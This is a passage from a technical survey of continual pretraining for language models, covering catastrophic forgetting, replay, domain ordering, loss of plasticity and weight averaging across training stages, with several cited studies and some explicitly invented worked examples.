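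Setting the eight corrections to zero reduced drift from 188% to 2.9% at the second layer and from 42% to 19% at the final hidden state, where other rows also contributed. But it also raised the mathematics loss from 0.846 to 0.902 nats, close to the original model's 0.904, so the same eight rows had produced nearly all of the improvement in mathematics.

The earlier comparison used the same model and tasks and measured drift at the end of the prompt, where these rows have the most direct effect. Some of the 26% drift on mathematics therefore probably came from this overlap in formatting. Drift within the reference solutions was lower, between 13% and 20%.

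Wu suggests limiting each correction to a fixed multiple of its pretrained row. Nobody has tested how much of the improvement would remain under such a limit.

### Better ways of writing facts

Learning isn't always weak when only the table can change. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, another model with a built-in n-gram table. For each fact, they first found the change in the table's output that would produce the new answer. They then solved for all the row changes together, with larger penalties for changing short or common n-grams.

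Solving for several facts together can avoid conflicts between their updates. Suppose the sum of rows a and s must rise by 1 to store one fact, and the sum of rows b and s must fall by 1 to store another. Raising s for the first fact would harm the second. The smallest change that stores both raises a by 1, lowers b by 1 and leaves s alone.

After 2,000 edits, the method succeeded on 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of new paraphrases. Ordinary gradient training of the rows read at the end of the subject's name succeeded on 99.0% of the original prompts but only 59.1% of the paraphrases. Generating several phrasings of each fact before editing helped, because the model often reads different rows for different phrasings. This explains only part of the difference, because the method still did better on paraphrases when gradient training used the same phrasings. The score on unrelated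 facts fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%, and after 5,000 edits the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

Those edits replaced known answers about named subjects. This is an easy case for a table because the subject's name supplies a distinctive address and the model can already answer questions of that kind. Inflecting Navajo requires learning a general pattern that applies to unseen words, and the table worked much less well for this.

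### What a code corpus would demand

The language examples had at most 128 tokens each, so the seven tasks totaled fewer than 4.5 million tokens. Most of the Pythia runs on code used 40 million, and commercial code phases use far more. A large code corpus would change many more rows and make collisions much more common.

Suppose the corpus contains 5 million different pairs of tokens and 5 million different triples, and each changes eight rows. If these changes were spread evenly over Qwen's 320 million rows, they would reach about 22% of the table, compared with 0.21% after the seven language tasks. For an English pair that never occurs in the code, the chance that at least one of its eight rows had changed would be 86%, up from less than 2%. On average, about two of the eight would have changed.

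Changing a row in the table doesn't necessarily change the model's answers. Hou and Wang (2026), in *When to Adapt*, added a small hashed table to frozen Qwen3 models and trained it on news or medical questions. In the two cases with the most overlap, 26% to 28% of the tokens in text from the other domain activated the table. A learned gate and the read-out kept the added vector to about 0.08% of the hidden state's size on average. With the table trained on news, 7.6% of the model's answers to medical questions changed, but gains and losses nearly cancelled and accuracy fell by 0.05 points. The main experiments used 1,000 training examples, and a table that had to store much more about code might need to change the hidden state more.

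Exact overlap may be a bigger problem than accidental collisions. Comments and documentation contain common English phrases, so training on code would directly update the rows for those phrases. Selecting rows by TF-IDF would protect the most common phrases, but it would also prevent the model from using their rows to learn new continuations in code.

Reversibility would remain a clear advantage at this scale, because removing the patch always recovers the original table. Collisions affect only how well the model predicts English while the patch is in use. A separate LoRA adapter is just as easy to remove. With the patch, developers can also find and remove individual rows, as Wu did with the eight rows, but they can't cleanly remove one task after later tasks have changed the same rows. To do that, they would need to keep a copy from before each task. For Qwen's full table, each complete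 copy at the patch's precision would take about 205 gigabytes.

The frozen backbone may limit learning before the table runs out of space. The table's addresses depend on only two or three tokens, while predicting code often requires matching a bracket or repeating a variable name from hundreds of tokens earlier. The table can add names and common phrases from a new library if the backbone already handles such patterns. But in a model that has never trained on code, the frozen attention layers would have to handle them without having learned them. Wu's experiments don't test that case, because Qwen3.8-Flash-Next could already solve 51 of the 64 programming problems before the first language task began.

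## Does retention hold over a long sequence of domains?

In longer experiments without replay, models usually get worse at older domains, but the decline isn't steady and doesn't affect every domain. Testing a model on text before and after a single code phase can't show whether forgetting would grow with each new domain, level off, or partly reverse when a later domain resembles the original text. It also can't show whether a different order of domains would have preserved more, what happens when an old domain returns, or whether the model still learns well late in the sequence.

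### A loss for every stage and domain

Researchers can record a long sequence in a matrix with a row for each training stage and a column for each domain. Let L(i, d) be the held-out loss on domain d after stage i. If the model trained on d in stage s, its forgetting of that domain by stage i is

F(i, d) = L(i, d) − L(s, d)

In this invented example, a model trains on text, code and mathematics and then returns to text. The figures are in nats per token.

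| After training on | Text loss | Code loss | Mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| Code | 3.30 | 1.20 | 2.60 |
| Mathematics | 3.25 | 1.45 | 1.90 |
| Text again | 2.98 | 1.60 | 2.15 |

Text loss rises by 0.30 nats during the code stage, falls slightly during the mathematics stage and recovers fully when the model trains on text again. Code loss rises during both the mathematics stage and the second text stage. Training on code lowers the mathematics loss from 2.80 to 2.60 before the model has trained on any mathematics, an effect researchers call forward transfer.

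Here too, an average over the old domains can hide a loss. Average forgetting falls from 0.30 nats after the code stage to 0.25 after the mathematics stage, even though the model forgot some code while training on mathematics. *TFGN* (2026) uses a similar matrix of perplexities and reports the largest forgetting on any one domain as well as the average.

Even a complete matrix measures only how well the model predicts text. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) describes training Llama-2-7B on twelve domains in turn and concludes that perplexity is often a misleading measure of a model's knowledge.

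### 159 domains in two orders

Yıldız and colleagues filled in the largest such matrix for GPT-2. For each model and domain order, they ran 12,561 tests of later checkpoints on earlier domains. Of the 159 domains, 27 came from Wikipedia and 132 from research papers. One order started with Wikipedia and placed similar domains next to each other, and the other was random.

The smallest model's average, reported earlier, was slightly better at the end than at the start, but the model got much worse on Wikipedia. The table shows its average perplexities.

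| Domains and order | Original model | Just after each domain | End of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, similar | 26.71 | 29.46 | 46.05 |
| Wikipedia, random | 26.71 | 33.70 | 37.50 |
| Research papers, similar | 28.18 | 16.98 | 23.18 |
| Research papers, random | 28.18 | 18.07 | 18.95 |

When the domains were ordered by similarity, perplexity on Wikipedia rose by 72% from start to finish, while perplexity on research papers fell by 18%. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also got much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with perplexity rising from 16.39 to 26.28.

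Some of this damage came before any later domain could cause forgetting. Average perplexity on Wikipedia was already above its original value just after training on each domain. In a separate check, held-out loss on some Wikipedia domains rose while the model trained on them. Yıldız and colleagues suggest that the original model, trained on a broad collection, generalised better than one trained further on a narrow part of Wikipedia.

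But a domain's position mattered too. When the researchers trained the model on the research papers first and Wikipedia last, the final model was much worse at the papers and better at Wikipedia.

The random order preserved more of what the smallest model had learned. Its average perplexity over all domains rose by 7% between the end of each domain's training and the end of the sequence, against 41% in the similar order. Yıldız and colleagues attribute this to the model accumulating knowledge. A simpler explanation is that a random sequence of mostly research papers keeps returning to related material, which acts like replay. This would also explain why Wikipedia, with far fewer domains, still fared badly. For the largest model, the two orders ended with almost the same average perplexity, 15.29 and 15.24.

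The models also forgot newly learned domains faster later in the random sequence. Yıldız and colleagues call this knowledge saturation, and limited capacity could be the cause. However, they shuffled the domains only once, so the later domains may simply have been easier to forget.

Some abilities declined and then returned. GPT-2 medium got worse at arithmetic while training on Wikipedia and improved again while training on research papers. Its general knowledge did roughly the reverse. *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (2026) describes a method for training a model on one area of mathematics after another. In its experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 8.7 points of accuracy on algebra and 4.6 on geometry, but training on some later areas restored part of the lost accuracy, perhaps because they use the same procedures. None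 of the four training orders tested caused a collapse.

Few tests of domain order include code. *The Art of Not Forgetting* (2026) reports one with five domains, including Shakespeare, news and the source code of the Python interpreter. Reversing the order changed the backward-transfer score from 0.24 to 0.44. The network had an unusual design that learns locally, so the size of the effect may differ in a transformer.

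### Eleven years of web pages

Updating a model every month creates a longer sequence of smaller changes. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 114 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dated from May 2013 to July 2024. In the main experiments, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first release, then on about 2.9 billion tokens for each of the 113 later releases.

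Some months are easier to predict than others, so Li and colleagues subtracted the loss of a reference model trained from scratch on all the months together. They call the difference regret:

R(i, j) = L(i, j) − L_ref(j)

where i is the latest month in training and j the month tested. The table shows average regret in nats. Zero means that the model predicts as well as the reference model.

| Training method | Older months | Current month | Future months |
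|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| No replay, peak learning rate lowered over the months | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, peak learning rate lowered over the months | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal shares for all months so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| New model from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

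Without replay, the model learned each new month best and forgot the most. Doubling the total training from 220 to 440 billion tokens lowered its regret on the current month from 0.027 to −0.011 but raised its regret on older months from 0.072 to 0.082. With half replay, the extra training lowered regret on older months from 0.024 to 0.007.

Giving every month an equal share of the training tokens protected performance on old months but left too few tokens for the newest month, which supplied less than 1% of them by the last stage. Half replay avoids this problem and still draws about 13 million tokens from each older month in the last stage. When Li and colleagues combined it with a falling learning rate, the model nearly matched the series of retrained models on older months and did better on current and future ones. It also needed 2.6 times less computation.

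Replay helped with some subjects and hurt with others. On mathematics questions, it lowered regret for older months from 0.048 to zero. On documentation for NumPy, a Python library from 1995, it lowered regret from 0.054 to 0.029. But on documentation for PyTorch, released in 2016, it raised regret from −0.020 to 0.020, because much of the replayed text came from before PyTorch existed.

The model trained without replay got better at NumPy until it reached the 2016 crawls, then got steadily worse until 2024. By contrast, performance on a given month's Wikipedia facts often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's crawl, even without replay, probably because later crawls contained the same facts. A model can therefore forget what was distinctive about an old crawl, such as its formatting, and still retain or relearn the facts in it.

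Every stage in this benchmark consists of English web pages, so the change from one stage to the next is much smaller than a switch from English to code. The success of 50% replay over 113 updates is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much replay a model would need if it alternated between text and code.

### Loss that falls before the data returns

A model can also get better at predicting an old text before it trains on that text again, even when the training in between is unrelated. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-1B on 100 news articles in a fixed order, with ten gradient steps on each, and went through the list five times. In the second round, loss on the first article rose until about the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the model reached the first article again, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten.

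The model never saw two articles in the same context, so it couldn't have learned from the text which one came next. When the researchers shuffled the articles in every round, loss on the first article kept rising until it came up again.

They measure early recovery as

(l_max − l_before) / (l_max − l_after)

where l_after is the loss just after training on an article, l_max is the highest loss before its return, and l_before is the loss immediately before its return. With invented losses of 1.0, 2.0 and 1.4 nats, the score is 0.6. An experimenter who measured only after training and just before the return would report 0.4 nats of forgetting, while one who stopped at the peak would report 1.0.

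Yang and colleagues found that training on an article also lowered the loss on nearby articles in the list, both earlier and later. Near the end of a round, the model trained on articles close to the first one in the cycle, and its loss on the first article fell. The output embeddings also followed this cycle. Along their main directions of movement, they traced a coil with one turn per round, moving back towards earlier values just before an article returned.

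The effect was weak in a 160-million-parameter model and much stronger in models with 410 million parameters or more. Freezing more of the lower layers weakened it. Unlike the recovery in the stability gap, this effect needs no replay, and it appears shortly before the model trains on the old data again rather than soon after a switch to new data.

A single sequence of text, code and text shouldn't produce this effect, because the model hasn't been through a full cycle. But if text and code alternate many times on a fixed schedule, a fall in text loss late in a code phase may come from the repeated schedule. Varying the order and length of the phases would test this. Yang and colleagues measured loss on the articles they used for training. The effect survived small changes to those articles, but nobody seems to have shown it for held-out text from a whole domain.

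### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A model can retain old domains well and still become worse at learning new ones. Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity. The loss matrix can't show it directly, because domains differ in difficulty. In the invented example, a mathematics loss of 1.90 nats could be good or poor for that amount of training. Finding out would require giving an earlier copy of the model the same mathematics training and comparing the results, or repeatedly testing how fast the model learns one fixed domain.

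The best-known recent evidence comes from a 2024 study by Dohare and colleagues. In its experiments with handwritten digits, networks lost plasticity after long training on changing data, and smaller networks lost it sooner, according to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026). Dohare and colleagues proposed resetting units with little activity as a remedy.

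Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the same effect in transformers with 5 to 314 million non-embedding parameters. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens each, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and averaged its loss over that training. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese remained new to the main model.

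At first, the larger models learned Vietnamese better after more cycles, presumably because experience with other languages helped. Later, every model began to learn it less well. The decline started after the first cycle in the 5-million-parameter model and after the seventh in the 83-million one. The researchers fitted the number of language stages before it began as

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 360 stages, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters, it predicts about 9 trillion.

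These predictions go far beyond the models in the experiment, and two of the eight sizes fitted the curve poorly. The changes in the Vietnamese test were also small, with an early improvement of little more than 1.5% in the 314-million-parameter model. The predictions do agree with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, in which 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion.

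Three small models also lost plasticity when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the decline doesn't require a change of domain. The 27-million-parameter model did last longer, falling below its first score after 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause. In one model, more than 95% of the feed-forward units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the model with the most severe decline showed no such trend over most of its training.

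Early training can affect later learning in a much shorter sequence too. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) split the training of models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters into two halves. The first half was either English or another domain (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). The second half was always 75% English and 25% the other domain. At every model size, models that started with the other domain finished with a higher English loss than those that started with English.

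Harwani and Zheng attribute this to early data taking up parameters that later training can't easily reuse. But the models that started with English also trained on more than twice as much English overall. The largest model trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes in total, so it could easily have had too little English. Mixing some English into the whole run reduced the gap, but it also increased the amount of English. A fairer test would give both models the same total amount of each domain and change only the order.

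### Averaging weights across stages

Developers can limit how far each stage moves a model by averaging its parameters with those from an earlier stage. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, do this several times during training. If θ_old holds the parameters from the end of the previous stage and θ the current ones, each averaging step replaces θ with

βθ_old + (1 − β)θ

They usually set β to one half. The model then continues training on the new domain from the averaged parameters, and the final average becomes θ_old for the next stage. The method needs one saved model but no old data.

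Averaging works much like a penalty on distance from the old parameters. With a penalty of ½λ|θ − θ_old|² and a learning rate of η, one gradient step gives

(1 − ηλ)θ + ηλθ_old − η∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the new domain. Averaging after every step gives the same update if β = ηλ and the learning rate for the averaged model is η/(1 − ηλ). Kleiman and colleagues average far less often, which saves computation but makes the match only approximate.

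Llama 2 7B was trained on mathematics problems and then on legal tasks. Ordinary training on law erased nearly all the gains in mathematics. Averaging the model's weights four times during the legal stage preserved about as much mathematics as 10% replay and reduced accuracy on law only slightly. Averaging once at the end, in equal proportions, failed to preserve the mathematics.

The results with code were less consistent. When Pythia-2.8B moved from mathematics to code, averaging beat replay, but the researchers suspect they chose poor settings for replay. When the same model learned mathematics, law and then code, replay did better than averaging. All these tests measured accuracy, and none of the language sequences had more than three domains. On twenty image tasks, averaging did about as well as a small amount of replay, but far worse than training on all the tasks together.

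Simple averaging slows the accumulation of forgetting but doesn't stop it. Suppose each stage would move the parameters by the same distance, at right angles to all earlier moves, and the developer averages once at the end of each stage, with β = ½. Averaging halves each move, so after n stages the model's distance from its starting point is ½√n times the length of one full move. By the curvature formula used earlier, forgetting grows with the square of this distance. One averaged stage therefore causes a quarter of the usual forgetting, and four cause as much as one ordinary stage. The model also moves only half as far towards each new domain.

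Averaging has had mixed results with larger models. Harmon and colleagues averaged Qwen2.5 7B with its coding version, and the resulting model lost a moderate share of the coding model's knowledge and gained little. They suggest that the two models had diverged too much, or that averaging more than two would work better. By contrast, *Thomson* (2026) reports that averaging the versions of a model from before and after training on new domains, followed by the usual instruction training, improved both domain and general scores over a model that had skipped the domain training. This worked only when the domain training had been strong enough. LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter training improved neither score.

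Weight averaging may also help a model that already replays many old examples. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) argues that a large store of old examples reduces forgetting but makes the model less able to learn new tasks. Its method resets selected weights to restore the model's ability to learn and averages weights to keep it stable.
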